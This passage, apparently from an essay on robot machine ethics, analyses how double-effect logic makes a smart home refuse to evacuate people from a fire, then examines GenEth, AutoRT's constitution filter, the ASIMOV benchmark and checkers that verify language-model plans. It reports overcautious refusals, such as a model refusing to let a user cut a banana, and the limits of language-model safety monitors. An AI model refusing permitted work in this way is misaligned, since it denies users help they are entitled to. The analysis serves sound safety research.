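Condition 4 depends on what "cause" means. HERA uses a but-for test, under which x causes y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. To apply it, the software sets x to "false", disconnects whatever normally produces x, and recalculates everything else. If y is now false too, x was a cause of y.

The test has a known oddity. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest person into the sea. He would drown with the others if the crew did nothing, so under the but-for test the throw is not a cause of his death, and double effect permits it.

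The same oddity would affect the smart home if it had two lamps, each bright enough on its own and each with a utility of −1. With both on, people could still see if either one failed, so neither lamp is a but-for cause of anyone escaping. Condition 4 would then allow the home to use two lamps, although it forbids using one. Lindner and colleagues mention that more elaborate definitions of cause exist for such cases, but their own examples did not require them.

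### The model and its four options

Dennis and Fisher printed a simplified model of the home with four mechanisms. The sign := means "is true exactly when":

lights_on := turn_lights_on

people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight

people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see

people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The model also includes the intended consequence of each action, which is that the lights are on for turning on the lights and that people leave the house for an evacuation attempt.

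The printed model does not connect the fire with danger. If danger_in_house stayed false, everyone would count as safe in a burning house. Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, include the missing link, fire → danger_in_house. The printed model's definitions also allow only one action at a time, although Dennis and Fisher list "both" among the options.

With the missing link added, and with zero for every utility that the model doesn't state, the four options come out as follows at night:

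| Option | Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail (0) |
| Lights only | People can see but stay in danger | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail (−1) |
| Evacuation only | Nobody can see, so nobody leaves | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail (0) |
| Both | Everyone leaves and is safe | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass (9) |

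The rule permits none of the options, including doing nothing. (Lindner and colleagues would put "not applicable" in that row, since they hold that double effect cannot evaluate refraining from action.) When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing by default. The home stayed passive because its designers had to choose some behaviour for that case, not because the rule permitted leaving people in a fire.

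Dennis and Fisher explain the refusal by condition 4 alone. If the lights in the "both" row were off, people could no longer see, leave or be safe, so the lights being on, a consequence worth −1, is a cause of a consequence worth 10. This explanation is correct, but conditions 2 and 3 also fail in the printed model. Condition 2 fails because the lights being on is an intended consequence with negative utility. Condition 3 fails because the model gives no utility to the only other intended consequence, people leaving the house, so no intended consequence is positive. Checking the two actions separately doesn't help, since neither has a positive intended consequence.

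The conclusion that the home would not evacuate comes from applying Dennis and Fisher's conditions to the model as printed. They do not draw it themselves, and the full program may differ. Other descriptions of the home don't remove the problem. In the Juno paper, leaving the house has a small negative utility that becomes zero in a fire, and in Dennis's slides leaving has a utility of −1.

If the printed model were the whole program, the home would not evacuate people in daylight either. They could see without the lamps, so condition 4 would no longer prevent evacuation. But leaving the house would still have no value in itself, and condition 3 would still fail.

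The obvious correction is to record safety as the purpose of the evacuation, as the designers surely meant. The Juno paper contains a method for this, developed for a different principle. Juno's designers found that users had trouble specifying the goal of each action, so they let users name general goals, such as "safe", and had the software work out which actions serve them. With safety as the only intended consequence, "both" passes conditions 2 and 3 and fails only condition 4, as Dennis and Fisher describe.

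### A small cost that counts as a harm

Condition 4 does not depend on how bad the means is. A utility of −0.001 for the lights would block the evacuation just as −1 does, and a utility of ten million for safety would not unblock it. This strictness is deliberate, because the principle is meant to stop a robot from justifying a serious wrong with a large enough benefit. But the −1 in the smart home was meant to discourage wasting electricity, and the condition treats that waste the same way as deceiving Mr Smith.

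The same problem can arise without a fire. In Dennis's slides, being able to see is worth 2 in some contexts. Turning on the lights would then have a net benefit of 1, but the home would still keep them off because they would again be a bad means to a good end.

An earlier paper, *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), considers whether a smart home should turn on a video game to keep a child quiet, assuming that playing is bad for the child. The utilitarian choice is to turn on the game, which lets the mother watch her favourite programme. Double effect requires the home to refrain, because it would be using something bad for the child to get some peace. Many parents would accept this refusal as considerate, but the same condition stops the home from evacuating in the fire, and that refusal seems absurd only because of a judgement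 from outside the model.

Choosing a different principle would have avoided the problem. A utilitarian reasoner compares totals of 0, −1, 0 and 9 and evacuates. For the 2021 version of the home, Dennis and colleagues proved by model checking that utilitarian and Kantian agents both eventually attempt an evacuation whenever they believe there is a fire. Their paper reports no such proof for double effect. The Kantian rule, which forbids using people merely as a means, only rules options out and does not rank the rest, so when there is no fire it would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. The researchers therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the options the Kantian rule allowed.

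Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, suggested matching the principle to the situation. For most civilian robots, he recommended a rule that an action should make things better for most people involved and worse for nobody. He thought disasters might call for a less strict principle, such as double effect. But double effect was still too strict for the house fire, which is a small disaster.

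### Moving the cost

The team behind Juno could not agree on how to resolve the case, which is partly why it remained unpublished until 2024. By then Dennis and Fisher were leaning towards a change in the model. Using up resources would become a consequence of the lights being on, and the negative utility would move there:

resources_used := lights_on

Now lights_on has a utility of 0 and resources_used has −1. To apply the but-for test, the software sets resources_used to "false" and leaves the lights on. People still see, leave and reach safety, so the negative consequence is no longer a cause of anything good. Conditions 2 and 4 pass, but condition 3 still fails until someone also records safety as the purpose of the evacuation. With these two changes, the option "both" passes all five conditions with a total of 9, while the other three options still fail.

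This change corrects the model, rather than merely fitting it to the wanted answer, if there is a reason for it apart from the fire. A fairly good reason is that people find the door because there is light, and they would find it just as easily if the electricity added nothing to the bill and caused no emissions. The Juno paper had also already attached the −1 to "electricity consumed" in one of its examples, without mentioning the problem with evacuation.

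The new arrow solves the problem only if the cost belongs to something that happens after the light comes on, such as the bill. A lamp has to draw current before it shines, so an engineer could just as reasonably make electricity a cause of the light. The cost would then be a means again, and the home would not evacuate.

The same manoeuvre would also excuse the lying robot. Give Mr Smith's false belief a utility of 0, and add a new consequence, "Mr Smith has been wronged", with a utility of −1:

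wronged := false_belief

Setting "wronged" to false leaves his belief, his exercise and his health unchanged. The wrong is now a side effect, the total is 4, and the lie passes all five conditions. Most people would call this cheating, because the deception itself makes the lie wrong. The software can't detect the difference, since it takes the arrows and the utilities as given. Moving the negative utility is reasonable for the lamp, but only because of facts about lamps and lies that the model doesn't contain. Anyone who can redraw the model after seeing its result can get almost any action past condition 4.

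An alternative would be to count ordinary running costs in the total for condition 5 but exempt them from condition 4. This would deal with lamps, lifts and phone calls together. Somebody would still have to list which costs are harms, and that list could be wrong.

A broader limitation of HERA, which Nallur identifies, is that a person has to build each causal model in advance and the robot can't change it when circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues accept this and propose letting a robot learn the utilities. In their example, a robot starts undecided about whether cakes are good and becomes 80% confident that they are after seeing somebody praise one. Such learning would not have helped in the fire. The home's values were already sensible, since it rated a lamp as slightly bad and safety as very good. It refused to evacuate because of the causal links between them in its model.

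### What approval leaves out

One claimed advantage of explicit rules is that the people they affect can read them. If residents, owners and other stakeholders confirm that the rules express their values, the system might seem correct by construction. Dennis asks in her slides what would then be left to prove.

Dennis and Fisher use the fire example to argue that people can approve every part of a model without seeing what the parts imply together. A resident could reasonably accept each part of this one: lamps use electricity, people need light to find the door, safety matters far more than the bill, and nobody should use a bad means to a good end. Translating the formulas into plain English would make them easier to approve, but it would not make the refusal to evacuate easier to foresee, because the refusal follows only from all the parts together. Dennis and Fisher missed it themselves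 because they had not fully grasped the conditions of the principle they were programming. The extra failures of conditions 2 and 3 support their argument, since even the short version they printed to explain the error seems to contain other errors.

A defender of approval could reply that the residents signed the wrong thing, and that they would have noticed the failure to evacuate at once if someone had shown them a list of situations with the home's decision in each. That is true, but reviewing decisions in particular situations is a form of validation, not a substitute for it, so this reply amounts to accepting Dennis and Fisher's conclusion. Dennis and Fisher tried to validate the home's decisions by model checking, with the requirement that it evacuate in every fire, by day or night. A list of situations can have gaps too, but a fire is among the first situations anybody would include.

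Approval also depends on whom the designers consult. Dennis and colleagues ask who counts as a stakeholder and, more importantly in their view, who gets left out. A guest asleep in the spare room has as much at stake in a fire as the owner, but will probably never see the rules.

### Learning the rule from judged cases

If people judge particular decisions more reliably than abstract rules, designers could start with the decisions, as Susan and Michael Anderson do with their program GenEth. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2018), they argue that autonomous systems should follow explicit principles drawn from a consensus of ethicists.

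An ethicist describes a case with two possible actions and states which is better. Each action gets a score for every relevant duty, positive if it fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, work through a case of the Andersons' in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable. The system can notify an overseer or not:

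| Duty | Notify | Don't notify | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect autonomy | −2 | 2 | −4 |

The accepted answer is not to notify, so the program needs a rule that prefers the second action when the differences are 0, 2 and −4. Many rules would work, including "autonomy always comes first". If ethicists also judge that the system should notify someone when refusing the medicine would be dangerous, that rule no longer fits. GenEth searches for a principle that agrees with every judged case and is no more specific than necessary. Its technique, inductive logic programming, produces readable conditions instead of the opaque weights of a neural network. For example, the Andersons' method produced the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and leads to either any harm or a severe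 loss of benefit.

Dennis and Fisher describe the result geometrically in their 2018 survey. Each duty is a dimension, and the differences between two actions are a point in that space. The principle uses inequalities to divide the space into regions, and the region containing the point determines which action the robot should prefer.

The Andersons and a colleague used such a principle to control a care robot, a Nao that they ran in simulation. It chooses among six actions, including charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer. Dennis and Fisher mention eight duties and list seven:

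- keep commitments;
- stay ready for use;
- minimise harm;
- do as much good as possible;
- avoid leaving the patient without interaction;
- respect autonomy;
- prevent immobility.

Staying ready mostly means having enough charge, so the robot weighs its battery against a patient's autonomy in the same calculation. Unlike condition 4, the inequalities can account for how large an effect is, so a slight loss of readiness need not stop the robot from preventing serious harm. The robot can also explain a choice by reporting how two actions compared on each duty and which part of the principle applied.

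Six actions make 15 pairs to compare. Agreement with the judged cases doesn't guarantee that the comparisons form a consistent ranking, so the robot could in principle face a circle of preferences like the one that left Bremner and colleagues' governor unable to choose.

The method would have had a clear advantage for the smart home. Any ethicist asked about a fire at night would have chosen to turn on the lights and evacuate, and GenEth could not have accepted a principle that contradicted that choice. But if nobody had asked about fires, the home's behaviour in one would have depended on how the program generalised from its other cases.

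### Whose intuitions?

In the Andersons' test, a panel of five ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the program can reproduce what ethicists think, but weaker evidence that its choices are right. The judges shared a profession with the people who supplied the training cases, and any bias they had in common would have raised the score.

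Hooker and Kim object to the whole approach for this reason. They argue that an intuition is not an argument, and that people's moral intuitions change with irrelevant details. One purpose of machine ethics is to avoid human error, so copying human intuitions seems self-defeating. They also doubt that professional ethicists have better intuitions than anyone else, but their evidence is weak. They acknowledge in a footnote that the research they cite examines whether ethicists act on their beliefs, not how good their intuitions are.

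The Andersons defend ethical expertise, which they say comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" (quoted by Hooker and Kim). They also expect ethicists to agree in many of the areas where people are likely to use such machines, and would not let a machine decide where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act, and that making no choice is also a choice. In the smart home example, the default was to do nothing, which left everyone inside.

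Another objection, from Hooker and Kim, concerns the scores. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to please ten thousand shareholders. They argue that violating her autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to prevent this, but only −2 if there were a single shareholder. GenEth's principle consists of inequalities, so this may not be the serious problem for it that it would be for a program that adds up its scores. One of the principle's regions could rule out any action that is much worse for autonomy, whatever the benefit. Whether one does depends on the cases the ethicists judged.

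Hooker and Kim replace intuitions with rules derived from the idea that a reason that justifies an action for one person must justify it for everyone. Someone who lies for convenience, for example, can't consistently want everyone to do so, because then nobody would believe the lies. On their account, notifying the overseer doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. But if it led to a loss of privileges, the patient would need to have given informed consent beforehand.

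They say that this removes any reliance on moral intuition and leaves human judgement only for matters of fact. The burning house is a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Double effect also has a long philosophical history and a precise logical form, and nobody disputed the facts to which its conditions were applied. Dennis and Fisher concluded that something was wrong because they were certain, without proof, that the home ought to evacuate. A derived principle can have the same kind of hidden consequence, and its designers would probably also rely on moral intuition to recognise it.

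## Rules in plain language for robots directed by language models

Engineers who use a large language model to direct a robot can state moral rules in ordinary English and rely on the model to fill the gaps, because it has learned some common sense from its training text. For example, if asked whether a house should turn on the lights to get people out of a fire, the model would almost certainly answer yes, even though nobody has written it a rule about fires, lamps or electricity bills. However, nothing forces the model to apply the rules it is given.

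### AutoRT and its constitution

Google DeepMind tried this on a large scale with a fleet of one-armed robots on wheels. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe how the robots chose their own tasks in four office buildings in order to collect training data. Over seven months they made about 77,000 attempts, with more than 20 robots working at once at the busiest times. Each attempt went through these steps:

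1. The robot drives to a spot with objects on it, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes the scene and names five objects.
2. A language model receives the description and a list of rules, and proposes tasks.
3. A second request to a language model, with the same rules, sorts the proposals. It assigns each task to a control program or a human operator, or rejects it and gives a reason.
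4. The software picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

Ahn and colleagues call the list a robot constitution, meaning rules in ordinary language that a language model has to follow when it directs a robot. Three of the rules adapt Asimov's laws. They omit the duty to prevent harm, so they would allow an AutoRT robot beside Winfield's hole to let a person fall in. They also rank self-protection above obedience, because people's requests endangered the robots more than the robots endangered people. The other, more practical rules forbid the robot to attempt tasks involving living things, handle sharp or electrical objects, lift anything heavier than a book, or try anything that takes two arms.

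In the notation of the corridor rule, the ban on sharp objects would be:

Sharp(x) → Forbidden(handle x)

A programmer would then have to specify whether Sharp applies to each object in the building. The AutoRT rule gives only a knife as an example, but the filter in step 3 also cited the rule when it rejected a task with scissors. When the researchers removed the constitution from the filter's instructions, the filter accepted the same task. The rule prohibited sharp objects, and the model supplied the fact that scissors are sharp. Such knowledge also eases the frame problem, because a model can answer that driving into a tower of soda cans will knock the tower down without needing an inference rule about soda cans.

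Once a logical program has stored Sharp(scissors), it removes the forbidden action from its list of options. A language model instead generates its answer piece by piece from likely continuations of the preceding text, which includes the constitution, so the constitution makes a forbidden answer less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that telling a model to follow rules doesn't guarantee that it will.

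The language model also doesn't flag contradictions in its instructions. One worked example in the filter's instructions approves putting beans into a coffee grinder, which conflicts with the ban on electrical objects unless it is a hand grinder. In classical logic, anything would follow from such a contradiction, but the model still filters tasks as usual.

### How much the filter caught

In a sample of 64 ordinary scenes, the system proposed 259 tasks, of which people judged 31 unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of those 31, along with 28 suitable tasks. The other 14 unsuitable tasks were all meant for human operators, who refused them.

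Ahn and colleagues also set up five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. They varied the instructions for proposing tasks and then applied the filter with the constitution:

| Instructions for proposing tasks | Suitable before the filter | Suitable after the filter | Unsuitable tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of harmful tasks | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 | 34 of 36 |
| No rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 | 35 of 41 |
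| The constitution | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 15 |

(The paper prints the last fraction as 26/39, but its other figures imply 10 of 15, which gives the same 67%.)

Using the constitution at both steps produced the most suitable tasks, but in that case the filter caught the smallest share of the bad ones. The first step had probably already avoided the violations a language model easily recognises, leaving the cases that both steps tend to miss. With only 15 such tasks the evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to treat a second language model as an independent check on the first.

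For this reason AutoRT also had safeguards that didn't depend on language. A robot paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and people could stop it with a physical button. Unless a barrier closed off the area, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight. One person usually watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand, so the 77,000 attempts are weak evidence of how the robots would have behaved around hazards such as knives.

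A misread rule can't disable the force limit. But the limit takes effect only once the arm is pushing too hard, and it wouldn't stop the arm from nudging a light cup off a table.

### Building a test of common sense

AutoRT's constitution fits on half a page because it covers one kind of robot in offices. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tried to generate rules for a much wider range of situations and to measure whether they help. They work at Google DeepMind too. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, consists of situations paired with instructions, and a model has to decide whether each instruction is undesirable. The set used for testing has five parts:

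| Part | Source of the situations | Instructions | Labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, automatic | Photographs with an added danger | 1,311 | 789 |
| Images, manual | Photographs chosen so that the answer depends on the picture | 159 | 0 |
| Injuries | US hospital reports | 319 | 163 |
| Dilemmas, automatic | Cases invented to break a rule | 200 | 35 |
| Dilemmas, science fiction | Plots recalled by a language model | 284 | 153 |
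| Total | | 2,273 | 1,140 |

The largest part started from harmless photographs of homes and offices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change to each, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then generated roles for the robot and instructions for each role. Picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. People voted on which instructions were undesirable.

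For the injury part, Gemini turned reports from hospital emergency departments into scenes. In one, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway and can either put up "Wet Floor" signs or leave without doing so.

This method produces dangerous scenes without endangering anyone, but Gemini both generated most of the situations and answered the questions in the main experiments. Human labels correct wrong answers, but they can't add dangers that Gemini didn't generate.

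### Generating and amending the rules

While inventing the image scenes, Gemini also wrote rules to prevent the undesirable actions. For the chainsaw picture, it wrote "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The researchers combined the resulting thousands of rules in several ways. The most successful was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it wasn't already covered and created no ethical conflict.

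They then had a language model amend the rules. The model generates a case in which a rule gives a bad result, adds wording to handle it, and repeats the process. Asimov's First Law, for instance, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the first cut injures the patient, so the amended law refers to minimising harm. Each amendment works like an exception to a defeasible rule, but without a stated priority. If two amendments conflict, the model has to resolve the conflict when it applies them.

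### Agreement with people

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro and compared its answers with the human labels. They ran each test twice. In the second run, they instructed the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. This was meant to show how much guidance comes from the rules themselves. Some of the results:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, good and bad reversed |
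|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Do what most humans would do | 77 | 85.0% | 66.8% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Do what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

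The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two numbers in the last row. The same average without a constitution is 58.6%, about 26 percentage points lower. In normal use, the constitution raises the figure by only about four points, from 83.6% to 87.7%.

Even those four points are uncertain. The model with a constitution was asked whether an instruction violates the rules, while the model without one was asked whether the instruction is undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues note that this vaguer question puts the model without rules at a disadvantage. They also picked the best constitution from hundreds scored on the same questions, so some of its lead may be luck. The reversed run is no fairer to the model without rules, which was told to get the answers wrong and had no other guidance.

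Rules can also make matters worse. The 32 generated rules scored lower than using no constitution until the researchers amended them. Ten amendments to Asimov's laws, however, lowered their average score over the two runs from 75.1% to 67.7%.

On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's agreement from 89.74% to 87.60% but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.61% to 92.03%. Each shift amounts to at most seven questions, so both are weak evidence. Still, the effect of an English sentence depends on the model that interprets it, whereas a logical formula has the same consequences in any correct prover. The highest agreement on the injury questions, 94.67%, came from Gemini with only six generated rules.

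Sermanet and colleagues recommend written constitutions partly because people can read and edit them. That is an advantage over the weights of a neural network, but the winning constitution is about as long as a short novel. Dennis and Fisher overlooked what five conditions implied for a fire, so nobody will foresee everything that 300,000 characters of amendments imply. Sermanet and colleagues call this constitution too long for people to analyse, and point to a set of 32 rules in 12,545 characters that averaged 82.3%.

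### Answers about pictures, and what a robot does

These percentages measure how a model answers questions. Even AutoRT's filter results, which come from real robots, count task descriptions, not movements. When the robots carried out the tasks, the most-used control program, a simple picking routine, succeeded in 21% of its attempts, while human operators succeeded in 82%. A failed grasp seldom causes an accident, but these results show that an approved description doesn't reliably predict what the arm will do.

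In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a second version of the benchmark, which uses text, images and short generated videos and comes somewhat closer to physical action. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy when choosing the most likely injury from four options after reading a description. They were worse at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, where the top score was 74%. Every model family was worse at recognising dangers in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

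One set of 164 images tested rules about the robot's own body. The instructions might state that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, that heavier objects need both arms, and that 20 kilograms is the limit. The model had to point to the objects the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke the stated constraint. The models were given the rule, but to apply it they had to judge weight, balance and grip from a picture.

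Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. In 56% of the videos, its answer was within half a second of the human judgement. A cup takes about half a second to fall to the floor from a shelf 1.2 metres high. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than the large ones. Giving the models more time to reason improved their results, but a robot doesn't have that time when a cup is falling. Jindal and colleagues also trained models specifically to reason about physical constraints, and these outperformed all the general models they tested.

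In a model card published on 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) claims that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a newer model that directs robots, makes significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring for people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also claims that the model stops a physical humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. This claim is about how a robot behaves, but it comes from the model's developer. Some factory robots already do much the same without a language model. Google has also introduced a benchmark that tests whether models directing a robot's movement software enforce safety constraints, watch the surroundings, recognise impossible tasks and ask a person when unsure.

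A model's answers in conversation can be a misleading guide to how it acts in a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found that models refused less often when controlling robots than in conversation. People can also deliberately manipulate such robots into dangerous actions, and *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists several benchmarks for this risk.

### A cup on the edge of a shelf

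Someone might tell a household robot to "put the cup on the edge of the shelf". The speaker may use a wheelchair and be able to reach only the front of the shelf, and the cup may be empty and made of plastic. Or the cup may be full of hot tea, and the shelf may hang above a baby's cot. We can only guess how a particular model would respond, but the wording of its rules determines how much it has to infer.

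AutoRT's constitution begins with a one-line rule, "A robot may not injure a human being". Putting down a cup injures nobody, so read literally, the rule allows the robot to put down both the plastic cup and the tea above the cot. If the model also counts possible injuries, it should refuse to put the tea there. But then it could refuse to put down the plastic cup too, since somebody might trip over it if it fell. The word "possibly" caused the same problem in the Nao program, but there the programmers set the threshold. Here the language model sets it, so an update to the model could change the threshold even if nobody edits the rule.

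A long list of rules gives the robot more guidance. One of the generated constitutions, with 306 lines, has a rule against dropping objects from a height, but placing a cup near an edge isn't dropping it. Another requires the robot to follow instructions carefully, which supports placing the cup near the edge, and to anticipate dangers, which supports placing it at the back of the shelf. It also puts people's safety above the robot's goals, which settles the case of the tea but doesn't help much with the plastic cup.

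An engineer could add a more precise rule, such as "never put an object within 10 centimetres of an edge". Almost any model would apply it the same way, and a person could check the result with a ruler. But on a shelf 15 centimetres deep, the rule leaves a strip of only 5 centimetres, so the robot could not put a cup 7 centimetres wide there. On a deeper shelf, the robot would put the cup out of the wheelchair user's reach. The rule would also still allow the robot to put hot tea above the cot.

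The generated constitutions contain examples of this problem. One rule forbids touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit some hospitals but would be a nuisance nearly everywhere else. In a live demonstration over a video call, a model with a constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it refused to let a user cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. It also forbade cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana as a failure of common sense, but not the egg, since people disagree about eating animals.

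With a general principle such as "do what a good person would do", the robot might handle both cups well. A good person would put the plastic cup near the front, with its whole base on the shelf, and would object to the tea. But the robot relies on the model's idea of a good person, which explains why the principle, amended once, did very well in the normal test and much worse when the researchers reversed good and bad. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" hardly depends on the model's values, but it gives no guidance about cups.

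The general principle works better than a list of rules for deciding whether a household robot should obey, ask or refuse, because no list will contain every combination of cup, shelf and person. Deciding exactly where the cup may stand requires measurements in centimetres, which ordinary software handles more reliably than a language model.

### Letting software check the plan

In a hybrid system, the language model proposes a plan in a fixed format, and a separate program accepts or rejects it before the robot moves. The program is a governor, and the condition it checks is a logical or mathematical one. For the cup, let c be the distance from the front edge of the shelf to the centre of the cup's base, r the radius of the base, e the robot's largest placement error and m a margin for small knocks. The condition is:

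c < r + e + m → Forbidden(release the cup)

With r = 3.5 cm, e = 1 cm and m = 2 cm, the centre of the cup must be at least 6.5 cm from the edge. Suppose the model interprets "on the edge" literally and proposes 3 cm. Part of the base would stick out over the edge, so the checker rejects the plan and returns the minimum distance. The model then proposes 6.5 cm, and the checker accepts. If the robot places the cup exactly there, its front is 3 cm from the edge, within reach of the wheelchair user, and the cup also fits on the shallow shelf.

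Unlike a constitution, this guarantees that the robot will not release the cup too close to the edge, whatever the model proposes. The proofs for ground robots also hold whatever the model proposes. The guarantee depends on correct values for r, e and the position of the edge, and a runtime monitor can check some of these while the robot moves.

It doesn't extend to the tea above the cot, because the condition contains no term for tea or babies. An engineer could add one:

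Hot(x) ∧ PersonBelow(shelf) → Forbidden(put x on shelf)

The robot then needs a way to determine whether the cup is hot and whether there is a person below, and the obvious candidate is the vision-language model. If the model mistakes the baby for a blanket, the checker applies its rules correctly and still approves a plan that could harm the baby. The pilotless aircraft had the same weakness with its landing sites. A hybrid is therefore only as reliable as the source of each fact. Measured distances are the most reliable, and facts from the language model are the least.

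A language model can also translate the rules themselves from English into formulas, a job that Bringsjord and colleagues gave to engineers. This saves work but adds another source of mistakes. "Keep fragile things away from edges" might become a formula that mentions only cups, and a glass vase near an edge would then pass every check. It is safer to translate the rules once and have a person review and finalize the formulas before the robot starts work, because a person can review twenty formulas but not every answer a model gives during the day.

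Designers also have to decide what the robot does when the checker rejects a plan. An AutoRT robot could attempt another task, but a robot already holding a full cup needs a fallback, such as setting the cup on a nearby table. If the model can retry without limit, it will eventually propose a plan that the checker wrongly accepts. Limiting the number of attempts and then asking the user what to do would reduce that risk.

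Using a second language model as the checker avoids writing formulas but gives up the guarantee. Sermanet and colleagues propose a protected "safety brain" of this kind, separate from the model that directs the robot. They did not build the complete system, but they tested the checking step on seven dangerous driving commands, such as ignoring a stop sign. Gemini caught five without a constitution or special prompting, and all seven with some of the generated constitutions. Every command in the test was dangerous, so a checker that rejected all commands, including safe ones, would also have scored 100%.

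Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. Adding layers helps only if they fail in different situations, which is the best argument for making at least one layer something other than a language model. In the block-stacking experiment, for example, a simple distance check could have caught the collisions that the governor missed, although it would need an exception for the block on which the arm was about to place the next one.
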